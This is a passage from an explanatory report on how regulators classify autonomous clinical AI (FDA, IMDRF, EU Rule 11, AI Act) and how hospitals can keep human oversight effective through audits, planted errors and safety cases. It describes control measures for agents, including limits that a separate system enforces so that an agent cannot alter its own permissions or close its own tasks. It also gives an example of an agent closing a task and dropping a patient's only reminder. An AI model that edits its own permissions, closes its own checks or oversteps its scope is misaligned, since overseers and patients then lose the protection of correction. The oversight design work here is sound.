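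The failures suggest this isn't enough. Tandem's dosing task was narrow, but the pump depended on a phone app that could drain the pump's battery. The Thai clinics had a fallback for poor images, but it sent too many patients on a long journey. The laboratory system that identifies microbes also had a narrow task and a measurable answer, yet the FDA received many reports of wrong identifications.

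The systems also differ in who could notice a mistake and how soon.

| Task | What the software settles by itself | Who could notice a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms in MASAI | Whether one or two radiologists read the scan | The radiologist, during the reading |
| Normal chest X-rays | The report | The patient's doctor, if the symptoms continue |
| Eye screening | Whether to refer the patient | Whoever does the next test, about a year later |
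| Insulin between meals | The dose | The wearer, often within minutes or hours |
| Prescription renewals after phase one | The renewal | A pharmacist at once, or a doctor afterwards |

The insulin pump is probably the most automated system in the table, and it is among the easiest to correct because a sensor keeps measuring the result. Software that wrongly clears an X-ray gets no such signal. This suggests that a hospital should worry less about how many steps the software takes over and more about whether anyone would notice an error in time. However, even an error noticed within minutes can kill if nobody can reverse it.

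The pattern may also partly reflect which systems researchers choose to study. Trials are easier to run on narrow tasks with clear answers, so those tasks have good evidence. Broader systems may have failed or succeeded without anyone measuring the result.

As designed, Utah's prescription renewals fit the pattern in having a narrow task, a list of exclusions and a doctor to fall back on, but their success is harder to measure. Agreement with a doctor is easy to count, but it doesn't show whether the drug keeps working and does no harm, which is what matters to the patient. The state has put off most of its outcome measures to the later phases, when the software may be renewing prescriptions without a doctor checking them first.

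## How do regulators take automation into account?

Utah wrote a separate agreement for each of its pilots. National regulators oversee too many products to do that, so they sort medical software into classes and set duties for each class. They sort mainly by how ill the patient is and what the output is for. The degree of automation usually changes a product's class only if it changes one of those two factors.

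### The 2014 risk matrix

The best-known sorting method comes from IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device: Possible Framework for Risk Categorization and Corresponding Considerations* (2014). An assessor first decides whether the patient's situation is critical, serious or non-serious. The assessor then decides what the output does:

- **Inform:** it gives the clinician background, such as a list of treatment options, and triggers no immediate action.
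- **Drive:** it guides the next step, for instance by sorting patients by urgency or picking out early signs of disease.
- **Treat or diagnose:** somebody acts on it immediately or soon, or the software helps to deliver the treatment.

Each combination has a category, from I (lowest) to IV (highest).

| Patient's situation | Treat or diagnose | Drive | Inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
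| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

One of IMDRF's examples of category IV is software that analyses a scan to tell a clot from a burst vessel in a patient with an acute stroke. The software is in category IV whether or not a neurologist also studies the scan, because neither axis covers who, if anyone, checks the output.

Autonomy still affects the category indirectly. A manufacturer can describe a stroke program as merely informing the neurologist, which puts it in category II, but could hardly say that about a program that places the order. Once an output counts as treating or diagnosing, it is already in the highest column, so removing the last human check doesn't change the category. IMDRF's 2025 document treats autonomy as a separate feature of a device, but the document doesn't assign classes.

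### Which advice the United States exempts

The FDA's device rules cover only software that counts as a medical device. In 2016 Congress took some CDS out of that definition, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. A program has to meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern such as a series of repeated measurements.
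2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as test results or guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

The first two criteria concern the software's input data, not its degree of automation. A single glucose result from the laboratory counts as medical information, whereas a stream of readings from a continuous monitor counts as a pattern. A program that reads brain scans is therefore a device even if a radiologist checks every scan.

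The third and fourth criteria take automation into account, because both assume that a professional receives the advice and decides what to do. A program that treats patients by itself or advises them directly has no such professional, so it can't qualify.

The FDA's current guidance dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced a nearly identical version issued about three weeks earlier. It is not binding, but it gives developers a fair idea of what the agency will enforce. To support independent review, the FDA recommends that developers name the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. It also recommends that the output point out missing or unexpected data for the particular patient. In the stroke case, a note on the medication list saying that the software had searched only the hospital's own records could help.

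Programs for urgent decisions fail the fourth criterion because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. The FDA adds that urgency makes automation bias worse. In one of its examples, a program takes the radiologist's score from a stroke patient's scan report, without analyzing the scan itself, and works out whether the doctor should start a specific drug. The program is still a device because it gives a specific directive and the decision is urgent.

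The agency also considers the "level of software automation" when it judges whether independent review is possible. But it gives no scale for automation, and none of its examples depends on automation alone.

A program that gives one specific answer would normally fail the third criterion, because the FDA regards it as directing the doctor. A program that gives a list of options, even a ranked one, meets the criterion. Under the 2026 guidance, however, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against a program that gives a single answer if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria. Examples in the guidance include a program that recommends a particular antibiotic and one that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease. This exception would not cover the risk calculator if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours.

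Such a program is still legally a device, so the agency could withdraw the leniency without a new law. Developers may also find FDA's published advice inconsistent, because *Step 6* of its online guide to the rules is stricter than the January guidance. Under *Step 6*, any risk score for a specific disease fails the third criterion. The January guidance better reflects current policy.

The experiments on reviewers give little support for trusting lists more than single answers. Spitzer and colleagues found that radiologists repeated a wrong diagnosis far more often when it came first in a ranked list than when they saw it alone. This was a single experiment with difficult cases, but if the result holds elsewhere, regulators' new leniency towards single answers is less worrying than it looks, and their acceptance of ranked lists is more worrying.

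The fourth criterion also depends on whether a professional could check the advice, not whether they will. The FDA exempts alerts about drug interactions and allergies, which are similar to those in the Australian prescribing experiment. The students in that experiment were able to check every drug, but still missed most of the dangerous ones that the software failed to flag. The exemption is probably still right, because correct alerts prevented most of the students' mistakes.

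Software that counts as a device goes into one of three classes, from low risk (Class I) to high risk (Class III). Devices in the same class can differ widely in autonomy. Mammography markers, stroke triage alerts and IDx-DR are all in Class II, although IDx-DR decides whom to refer without an eye doctor. The makers of IDx-DR supported it with a clinical trial, whereas most AI devices reach the market after their makers show that they resemble an existing device.

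### The FDA's ideas for generative AI

Generative AI, which produces new text or images, fits this system poorly because its answers vary and a chatbot can explain a symptom, recommend a drug and order it in one conversation. In *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper released on 18 August 2026, the FDA asks for views on how to deal with this. The agency says the paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy, and leaves open whether the ideas would need new legal powers.

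Its main proposal is a chart with two axes. The vertical axis is the harm that could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. The horizontal axis is what the software does, and Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes four bands:

- information that doesn't direct anyone to act, such as a heart-risk score
- information that directs an action, such as advice to go to an emergency department
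- action under a clinician's supervision
- fully autonomous action

This scheme has a separate axis for automation, unlike the 2014 matrix. Two programs that treat the same disease are in different bands if one waits for a clinician and the other doesn't. The low end of the scale is also divided more finely, to separate information from instructions.

Autonomy alone doesn't make a product high-risk. In the FDA's examples, a program that prescribes antibiotics by itself for confirmed strep throat ranks as lower risk than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke by itself. Software that only gives patients information can also rank as high-risk if a wrong answer could kill them, such as when it tells them how to adjust their long-acting insulin or whether their chest pain needs emergency care.

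Other factors can also change a product's position. The law firm WSGR says, for example, that a measurement users can't check may be risky even if it doesn't tell anyone what to do. The same output may also be riskier for a patient than for a professional, or for a generalist than for a specialist. According to Innolitics, the FDA doesn't consider an instruction less directive because it adds "talk to your doctor". The agency would also judge a chatbot on realistic long conversations, since a conversation that starts with general information can drift into telling a patient what to do.

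The chart does not yet have legal consequences. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that it is unclear how the chart relates to Classes I to III, or how much testing each region would require. The chart also doesn't settle which generative AI products are devices.

### Testing software the way medicine tests doctors

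The FDA is considering a "competency" approach to evaluating chatbots, because nobody can test a chatbot on every question that patients might type. Medical schools similarly can't examine a student on every patient they might meet, so they test knowledge and judgment on a sample, then watch the student work under supervision.

The first part would be benchmarking on large sets of standard tests that don't involve patients. Innolitics lists ten elements, including recognising emergencies, staying within the intended use, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses and performing equally well for different groups of patients. Sending everyone to the emergency department would count as a failure, as would missing an emergency. One element, which applies only to agents, is whether the agent notices when a tool has returned an error and stops for human approval before doing something irreversible.

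The second part would be clinical confirmation. The five options, from least to most demanding, are:

1. running the software on past patients' data
2. running it alongside real care with its outputs hidden
3. having trained actors play patients
4. having clinicians judge its work on real cases
5. a prospective study, which could be a randomised trial

The riskier the product, the further up this list its maker might have to go.

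In both parts, the FDA would assess the finished product and not the language model inside it. A hospital agent with a narrow set of permitted actions and a general chatbot could use the same model and behave very differently.

A high examination score may be weaker evidence of how software will handle untested situations than of how a doctor will. A doctor who can answer hard questions about strokes can almost certainly also tell a medication list that was left blank from one stating that the patient takes no medications, but software may lack that kind of common sense. A benchmark of the software alone also can't show what happens when a clinician reviews its work. The FDA seems aware of this, since WSGR reports that it may treat the clinician and the AI together as the thing to be tested. The agency also asks whether some products should be compared with the care patients would otherwise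 get, including no care at all. That comparison would greatly help autonomous products for places with few doctors.

### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after it

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if its maker monitors it closely afterwards. The maker could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule, have independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watch for changes over time in the patient population or the model.

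Innolitics, a firm that sells regulatory services to device makers, has campaigned since 2024 for less testing before launch in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. It argues that a study before launch captures one version of the software in one group of patients, while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. This is a good argument for monitoring but a weaker one for less testing, because monitoring finds an error only after patients have been exposed to it.

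Suppose an autonomous product handles 10,000 requests a month and makes a dangerous error in one of every 500. Independent clinicians review a random 100 outputs each month and recognise every error they see. They have about an 18% chance of finding at least one error in the first month. After three months, they are still more likely than not to have found none, and about 60 patients have received a dangerous output. If a clinician had had to approve each output, they would have found some of those errors in the first week. The trade is therefore riskiest for the most autonomous products, unless something else reveals their mistakes, as a glucose sensor does for an insulin pump.

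An FDA pilot called TEMPO already lets some products reach patients early. The FDA announced it on 5 December 2025, and it covers digital devices used in a Medicare payment programme for chronic conditions, according to Jones Day's *FDA Drives Digital Health Forward With Pilot Program for Chronic Condition Devices*. JD Supra's *TEMPO pilot enrollment begins* reports that makers whose products lack authorisation can ask the FDA not to enforce requirements such as premarket authorisation. The agency reviews data from real use.

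The conditions mentioned for TEMPO include prediabetes, heart failure and depression. Prediabetes is a sensible condition for learning from real use, because finding a mistake at the next blood test is usually soon enough. Heart failure and depression, however, can get much worse between data reports.

### What the commenters wanted

Comments on the discussion paper closed on 19 October 2026. The FDA received more than 500, with widely varying advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists.

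The most detailed objections to the chart come from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, whose members include device makers and AI developers, supports using the two axes to decide how much evidence a product needs but opposes using them as an unofficial classification system. It warns that sharp boundaries would tempt companies to design products around the categories instead of the risk, and that the line between informing and directing is too vague for reviewers to apply consistently.

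The Chamber also dislikes the word "competency", because it could suggest that software has general, human-like ability. It would rather test each task the device is supposed to perform. That seems right for a product that only renews prescriptions, but less convincing for a chatbot that patients can ask about anything, since nobody can list its tasks in advance.

Provider groups focused on accountability for a device's safety and performance, which they want developers to bear, Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. The American Medical Association (AMA) called for oversight based on risk. Its members had gone further on autonomy in June, when they adopted a policy that AI should be an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker, according to the AMA. Strictly applied, that policy would rule out products in the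 top band of the FDA's chart, however safe they were.

Formal rules may be a long way off. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the key guidance came years after that. In the meantime, the agency made policy through individual decisions, and it may do so again. In December 2025 it cleared UpDoc, a product built on a language model. Innolitics describes UpDoc as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol, supervised by a clinician.

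### Rule 11 and the AI Act in the European Union

The European Union has no equivalent of the American exemption for advice that a doctor can review. Under Rule 11 of its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa or higher. It is in Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and in Class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. A notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess devices, must check products in Class IIa or higher before they are sold.

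Almost any treatment decision could kill somebody in unusual circumstances, so a literal reading of the EU rule would put much software in Class III. The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, which brings together the national authorities, reads it less strictly in its software guidance, MDCG 2019-11. The group revised the guidance in June 2025 but kept the link to IMDRF's 2014 matrix. Software that treats or diagnoses in a critical situation is in Class III. Software that drives care in a critical situation, or treats or diagnoses in a serious one, is in Class IIb. The other six combinations of role and situation are in Class IIa.

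Autonomy therefore has an indirect effect, as in the 2014 matrix, and even less effect in non-serious conditions, where every cell has the same class. The wording of Rule 11 also fits autonomous software awkwardly, because it refers to information used to take decisions, which suggests that someone other than the software takes them. Software outside the rule's descriptions falls into Class I, the lowest class, but a regulator would be unlikely to accept that a program belongs there because it makes the decision itself.

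One European rule, Rule 22, responds directly to automation. It puts a treatment device in Class III if its built-in diagnostic function largely determines how the device manages the patient, and it lists closed-loop systems as an example. An ordinary insulin pump is in Class IIb, so a pump moves up a class if it also measures glucose and sets its own rate. In 2019 the FDA put software for the same purpose in Class II, with special requirements.

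The EU's AI Act adds a second set of duties. It classes an AI medical device as "high-risk" if a notified body has to assess it, which includes most AI software covered by Rule 11, whether or not the software is autonomous. Article 14 requires the developer to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, reject or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias.

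Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the system's risk, its level of autonomy and the context of use. Autonomy therefore affects the kind of supervision the law requires, but not the system's risk class. The article does not require a person to approve every output, and it sets no minimum for the share of errors that people must catch. Its reference to automation bias is welcome, but awareness offers only modest protection, since the Australian students knew that the alerts could be wrong and still followed many of the wrong ones.

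These duties were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In May 2026, EU lawmakers reached a deal on the digital omnibus, a package of amendments that moves the date to 2 August 2028. The rules could change again before then, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Rule 11 and moving medical devices to a part of the AI Act where the high-risk duties would not apply to them directly.

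### One antibiotic program under both systems

Suppose a company has a machine-learning program for adults with a sore throat and a positive strep test. The program reads the test result, allergies and current drugs from the patient's record and chooses an antibiotic and a dose. In the first version, it shows its choice and reasons to a physician, who writes the prescription. In the second, it sends the prescription to the pharmacy by itself.

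| | Advice to a physician | Acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| US status | Exempt, or a device whose rules the FDA doesn't enforce | Device |
| US duties before sale | No FDA review | FDA authorisation |
| US duties after sale | No device duties enforced | Quality system and reports of serious problems |
| EU class | IIa | Still IIa under the guidance |
| EU duties before sale | Assessment by a notified body | Assessment for the new intended purpose |
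| Article 14, from August 2028 | Physician can question and reject each choice | Someone can monitor the system, reverse its choices and stop it |
| Permission to prescribe | Physician has it | Needs a waiver or a change in the law |

In the United States, the switch from advisory to autonomous greatly changes how the software is regulated. The advisory version closely resembles the antibiotic program in the FDA's examples because it uses a recorded test result rather than a raw signal, the decision can wait a few minutes, and the physician can see the reasons. The autonomous version fails the third and fourth criteria because no professional receives the advice. It would probably need authorisation as a new type of device, since the FDA had cleared no AI service that prescribes without a clinician as of June 2026. State law would be another obstacle, which is why Utah had to waive some of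 its rules.

In the European Union, most of the company's duties already apply when the program only gives advice. Making the program autonomous doesn't change its risk class, because strep throat is usually not serious. A notified body might argue for a higher class because the wrong antibiotic can kill a patient with an allergy, but that argument applies to both versions. For the autonomous version, the company would need new clinical evidence and a different plan for human oversight. Data-protection law would also restrict decisions about a patient's health made entirely by software, and would usually require explicit consent. Under European medicines law, prescriptions are expected to come from a qualified professional, so the autonomous version might be ruled out before these questions arise.

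The result is almost the opposite for a stroke program. In the United States, it is a device whether it only informs the neurologist or starts the treatment, because stroke treatment is urgent. In the European Union, it could be in Class IIa if it only informs the neurologist and Class III if it starts the treatment.

### Should the level of automation decide the class?

In *The Strange Case of Dr. Watson* (2020), an article about liability for systems such as IBM's Watson, the legal scholars Francesca Lagioia and Giuseppe Contissa argue that the level of automation should itself be a factor in how regulators classify a device. How a physician and the software share the work changes the risk, and a classification based on purpose and severity can miss that change.

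The antibiotic program supports their view. Its two versions get the same European class, although only one lets someone catch a missed allergy before the patient takes the drug. A chest X-ray program that marks suspicious areas for a radiologist can also end up in the same class as one that clears X-rays it judges normal without a radiologist reading them. If the second program misses a tumour, nobody else looks for it.

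Basing a product's risk class on automation would reward companies for adding a nominal reviewer. If approval by a clinician put a product in a lower class, a company could avoid the stricter duties by adding an approve button to an autonomous program, without changing the model or reducing its errors. The clinician's review might not make the product any safer. In the experiments, clinicians typically caught well under 80% of the software's mistakes, and some reviewers would have made a very accurate system worse.

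Systems are also hard to rank by automation, as the pairs that differ in both stage and independence showed. Two researchers who rated the same devices agreed only moderately on the stage of automation, and companies would have a financial interest in the rating. A higher risk class could also delay products that help people who would otherwise get no care, such as the young people with diabetes who never went to an eye doctor.

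These objections count against a rule that always puts more automated software in a higher class. They are much weaker against using the level of automation to decide what a manufacturer has to prove. Regulators could require the maker of the advisory antibiotic program to show how often physicians catch its mistakes and how often they reject its good choices. They could require the maker of the autonomous version to show how accurate the program is by itself and how anyone would find out about a wrong prescription. A company would then benefit from adding an approve button only if it could show that the person pressing the button improves the result.

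## How can human oversight stay effective as automation rises?

Requiring a person to approve the software's output makes care safer only if that person corrects more harm than they add. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They describe three increasingly demanding goals for the person overseeing the software: taking over when it fails, catching its wrong outputs, and relying on it so selectively that the two together do better than either alone. In experiments, people working with AI have on average fallen short of the third goal.

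### What a reviewer needs

Suppose an agent has drafted the alteplase order for the stroke patient, and a neurologist has to approve it. The neurologist needs time to check the order before the infusion starts, and information about the case that the agent hasn't summarized or otherwise shaped. They need to be able to choose the treatment themselves and to know how this agent tends to go wrong. They also need the authority to reject the order, and to switch the agent off if it keeps making the same mistake.

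Clinicians overseeing an AI need time, expertise, information and the authority to act, and a surplus of one rarely makes up for a lack of another. A neurologist with a free hour and thirty years' experience may still not find out that a patient takes warfarin if their only source is a medication list that leaves it out. A nurse who does find out can't help much if stopping the order requires calling a consultant who isn't answering.

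Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues argue in *Beyond Automation* (2026) that a human overseer must be competent and independent, not merely present. The paper is conceptual, so it doesn't measure how much either quality contributes. The experiments on automation bias support the need for independence, since breast-screening readers caught more of the AI's misses when they worked without its prompts.

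### From approving every case to auditing samples

As software takes on more work, people usually move from approving each output to handling the cases the software passes on, and then to checking samples and setting limits.

| Form of oversight | When people can catch an error | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approving every case | Before it affects the patient | Errors that take as long to find as doing the task |
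| Handling exceptions | Before it affects the patient, in those cases only | Confident mistakes in the cases the software keeps |
| Auditing samples | Afterwards | Rare errors, and errors that do harm before the next audit |

Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 requests a week to renew prescriptions. The AI recommends renewing 720 and refers 280 to doctors, the same proportions as in Utah's early results, and five of the 720 renewals would be dangerous. If doctors review every case before renewal and catch 60% of the dangerous ones, two get through. If they review only the 280 referred cases, all five get through. They could also audit a random tenth of the automatic renewals, for a total of 352 cases a week. The audit would find a dangerous renewal about once every two weeks, after the pharmacy had received it.

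Audits can reveal problems that case-by-case review can't. A radiologist who reads 30 scans a day won't notice that a program's miss rate has risen from 5% to 8%, but someone who compares thousands of results might. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight, and recommend combining it with real-time oversight of single outputs. They add a compliance layer, in which, for example, a hospital officer uses patient reports to require changes to the model.

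A hospital that replaces approval with audits gives up some protection for individual patients. It would benefit from starting the audits while doctors still approve every case, so that it knows which errors they catch before it ends that approval. There is no accepted standard for when to make the change. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* notes that existing frameworks don't clearly define how oversight should scale with autonomy, or what level of review remains meaningful.

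### Consultations that a physician approves afterwards

An AI can also do most of a consultation and leave the decisions to a physician who reads the case later. Google tested this in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025). Its system, g-AMIE, interviewed patients by text but could not give them a diagnosis or personal medical advice. It then sent a summary of the case, with a proposed diagnosis and plan, to a physician, who made the decision.

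The patients were actors playing 60 scenarios. Two comparison groups, one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants and one of primary care physicians, did the same job under the same restriction. The AI took better histories and wrote better summaries and proposals than either group, and the final decisions were better too. Overseeing the AI took physicians less time than whole consultations had taken in earlier work.

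As the researchers acknowledge, the comparison was probably unfair to the clinicians, who don't normally work under such a restriction. The result also doesn't show how much the physicians' review added, since good drafts can lead to good decisions even if the reviewer changes little. To measure that, Google would have had to put errors into some drafts and count how many the physicians corrected.

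Reviewing a case later lets the physician choose a quiet moment, but by then the patient has left. If the AI never asked about blood thinners, the physician has to notice the gap and contact the patient. For later review to work, physicians would need an easy way to contact patients and enough time in their schedules to do it.

A more ambitious idea is to have an AI manage a patient over several visits. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* (Liu and Liu, 2026) describes a simulation in which AMIE, the system that g-AMIE adapts, revised its plans from visit to visit and reasoned about management about as well as primary care physicians, or better. Liu and Liu caution that good reasoning doesn't guarantee reliable execution. On *PhysicianBench*, which tests long tasks in patient records, the best system succeeded 46% of the time.

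### Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's

Reviewers who write down their own decision before seeing the AI's output can't simply copy it. The evidence for this safeguard is indirect and comes mostly from comparisons like the breast-screening one. After seeing the AI's answer, a reviewer could still abandon a correct decision, or stick to a wrong one because they have already committed to it.

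The main drawback of having doctors record their own decision before seeing the AI's draft is the extra time, because they have to do the whole task. Suppose checking a draft takes one minute and deciding independently takes another five. Doing both for a hundred cases takes 600 minutes instead of 100, which would remove most of the software's benefit. If doctors decide first in a random tenth of cases, the total is 150 minutes.

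Sampling does little to protect the other 90 patients directly, but it gives the doctor some practice and shows how often the software changes their mind. If the hospital later establishes the right answers, it can also count how often the doctor accepted the software's errors and how often they rejected its correct outputs.

### Choosing which cases need a closer look

A hospital can also concentrate the checking on the cases where it matters most. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* proposes four triggers for closer review:

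- the severity of the harm if the AI is wrong
- how irreversible or urgent the action is
- uncertainty in the AI's output, or conflict between that output and the clinician's judgement
- a known risk that the software works less well for some groups of patients

A reversible task with little uncertainty would need only a brief check. For a riskier task, the physician would have to reason independently and give specific reasons for approving the AI's output. The riskiest tasks would go to a second reviewer.

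Uncertainty is probably the least reliable trigger for a full check if it depends on the software's own estimate. The agent that missed the patient's warfarin had no basis for reporting uncertainty, because its medication list looked complete. Severity and irreversibility avoid this problem because the hospital can decide in advance that every alteplase order needs a full check, regardless of the agent's estimate.

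Fixed rules about missing data can also help. *Designing and evaluating large language model-enabled clinical decision support for heart failure* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes that software should block or downgrade its advice when it lacks critical information. For example, it should not recommend a higher dose of a drug that can raise potassium without a recent potassium result and kidney test. Nobody has tested the framework in a working system, but such a rule is easy to write and doesn't rely on the model to detect when information is missing.

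Irreversibility can be hard to judge. In an example from Liu and Liu, a patient stable on warfarin is travelling when a blood test is due. An agent postpones the test, continues the usual dose, tells the patient that the last result was fine and closes the task. Each step may be reasonable, and anyone could reverse the postponement. But closing the task may have removed the only reminder, so nobody is responsible for the test while the patient's blood may be getting dangerously thin.

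Liu and Liu therefore suggest asking whether staff can still correct the patient's care. That depends on the patient's physical condition, whether staff can reach the patient in time, and whether they have enough reliable information to see the problem. To keep such tasks from being overlooked, Liu and Liu propose a ledger that lists each outstanding task with a deadline and an owner. The blood test would stay on the ledger until somebody had reviewed the result, even if the agent had finished its own work. The ledger and the proposed thresholds for intervening still need testing.

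Too many triggers cause alert fatigue. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) suggests putting more AI between the first alarm and the human. Cheap models would sort the cases, stronger ones would examine the doubtful ones, and people would see only those that remained unresolved or had high stakes. This could save reviewers a lot of time. But if all the models read the same incomplete medication list, they may all make the same mistake, and the case would never reach a person.

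### Caseloads and planted errors

A doctor who has two hours to approve 120 renewals has one minute for each. If a proper check takes four minutes, the doctor can properly check only 30. A caseload limit forces the hospital to pay for more reviewers, give the software fewer tasks, or admit that most of the renewals go out without a real review. There is no well-tested figure for how many AI outputs a clinician can safely review in a day, and the safe number must vary a great deal between normal X-rays and chemotherapy plans.

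A hospital can test whether its limit is low enough by planting errors. Airport security software similarly inserts images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags. In a clinic, the system would occasionally show a draft with a wrong dose, record whether the doctor rejected it, and then withdraw it. Researchers have planted errors in many experiments on automation bias, but doing so as a routine safeguard for clinical AI is still only a proposal.

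Suppose doctors catch 40 of 50 planted errors. Their measured catch rate is 80%, but with only 50 errors the true rate could be noticeably higher or lower. A standard way to calculate the range is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured rate (0.8), n is the number of planted errors (50), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is roughly 67% to 89%, so a hospital that requires a catch rate of 80% can't be confident that its doctors meet it. With 200 catches out of 250, the interval would narrow to about 75% to 84%. If one draft in 50 contained a planted error, collecting 250 of them would take 12,500 drafts. Pooling results across a department would be quicker, but it could hide a doctor who catches very few errors.

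If planted errors are more obvious than the software's real mistakes, the measured catch rate will be too high. Doctors who expect traps may also start rejecting good drafts, so the hospital should count wrong rejections as well. Most seriously, a planted order could reach a patient, so the system has to block such orders automatically, whatever the doctor decides.

### Practice without AI, and what happens when it stops

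Regular work without AI could keep skills from fading, though the colonoscopy studies have conflicting results on whether experienced doctors lose skills. Practising this way on real patients could harm some of them. In the invented stroke example, clinicians alone miss 200 strokes in 1,000, while AI with a fairly weak review misses 30. If a hospital switched the AI off for one patient in ten, it would miss about 17 more strokes per 1,000 patients.

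Practice on old scans with known answers avoids that harm and gives immediate feedback. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* recommends simulation and case-based training, mainly for high-risk tasks and those where the software does most of the work. It also says hospitals should protect time for this training instead of assuming clinicians have spare hours. It isn't known how much practice a doctor needs.

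Even well-practised doctors need enough time to take over when software fails. If the clinic's renewal software stops for a week, doctors have to handle its 720 automatic renewals themselves, which adds 48 hours of work at four minutes each. The clinic needs to decide in advance who would do this work and which drugs can't wait.

For agents that follow patients over time, Liu and Liu propose that monitoring continue and the list of unfinished tasks stay available when the agent stops. A handover would be complete only when a named person had confirmed the patient's situation and accepted responsibility, so acknowledging an alert would not be enough. They also recommend testing the arrangement by deliberately interrupting the agent, including through failures of the systems it shares with its backup. If a list of unfinished blood tests is on the same server as the agent, for example, one crash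 could make both unavailable.

### What a clean audit can prove

Suppose auditors examine 3,000 random cases and find no serious errors. The true error rate could still be above zero, because they may have been lucky. If the rate is p, the chance of finding none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/3,000, or about 1 in 1,000

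A service that handles 100,000 renewals a year could therefore pass this audit and still make up to about 100 serious errors a year. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how many errors doctors make when they renew prescriptions themselves, so the hospital should audit their renewals too.

The calculation also assumes that the auditors recognise every serious error. If they find only 80%, the limit rises to about 1 in 800. If they find only 67%, the lower end of the interval for the planted errors, it rises to about 1 in 670. An auditor who works from the same incomplete records as the software may find far fewer.

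The result applies only to the software version the auditors examined and to patients similar to those in the sample. A sample that mixes many drugs also provides little information about any one of them. With 300 cases for each of ten drugs, the limit for each drug is about 1 in 100.

### The automation scope of practice and the autonomy safety case

A nurse's scope of practice defines what the nurse may do and when to call a doctor. The automation scope of practice does the same for software. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* proposes that a hospital give each task a tier, adjust the tier according to the four triggers, and record who may act on the output and who must check it.

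| Tier | What the AI may do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Give information or options only | Final diagnosis, chemotherapy dosing |
| 1 | Draft or retrieve low-risk material for review | Visit notes, summaries of past results |
| 2 | Analyse, with a physician accepting each result | Possible diagnoses, drug interaction flags |
| 3 | Act within fixed rules | Follow-up appointments, monitoring reminders |

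Tier 0 contains the tasks that the hospital may never delegate, so the tier numbers don't run from least to most dangerous. A task can move to a stricter tier for a particular patient, for instance if the patient becomes unstable or important data are missing.

The scope lists permissions, but showing that they are safe requires a safety case. *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes a safety case as a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for its intended use in a defined setting. The system's developers usually write it, and writing down the assumptions lets other people challenge them.

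Liu and Liu, who proposed the A0 to A4 scale, extend this into an autonomy safety case. It links the software's authority in a particular workplace to evidence from that workplace and records the remaining risks. If the supporting conditions fail, the hospital withholds the action, reduces the software's autonomy or suspends it.

One proposal would make part of the oversight of long-running agents automatic. If a patient's situation changed enough that the original permission no longer fit, the agent would lose some or all of its authority until a person renewed it. An alert alone would leave the agent running while someone decided what to do. A separate system would enforce the limits so that the agent couldn't alter its own permissions or mark its own tasks as complete.

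*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* recommends an approval committee with members from clinical leadership, informatics, safety, legal affairs and the relevant specialty. It would make sense for the developer to sign off on the model's tests, the committee on the local evidence and the decision to delegate, and a named clinician on the daily limits. No trial evidence supports any of these arrangements, and a small clinic might struggle to staff the committee.

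### A plan for renewing one drug

Suppose a clinic wants AI to renew prescriptions for lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug that can raise potassium and affect the kidneys. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

The scope lets the AI renew lisinopril at the same dose for 90 days if the patient is an adult with a recent blood-pressure reading and normal potassium and kidney results from the past year. The AI may not start the drug or change the dose. It must pass the case to a clinician if the patient is pregnant, reports a new symptom, takes a new drug that interacts with lisinopril, or is missing results.

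Automatic renewal doesn't clearly belong to any one tier. Choosing a treatment is in Tier 0 and checking a medication is in Tier 2. To put renewals in Tier 3, the committee would have to argue that repeating an unchanged prescription is more like a protocol-based follow-up than a new choice of treatment. That seems reasonable for a stable patient, but it depends on the prescription staying the same, which is a good reason to keep dose changes out of scope.

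The clinic handles 1,000 eligible renewals a month and moves through three stages:

| Stage | What the AI may do | Human check | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
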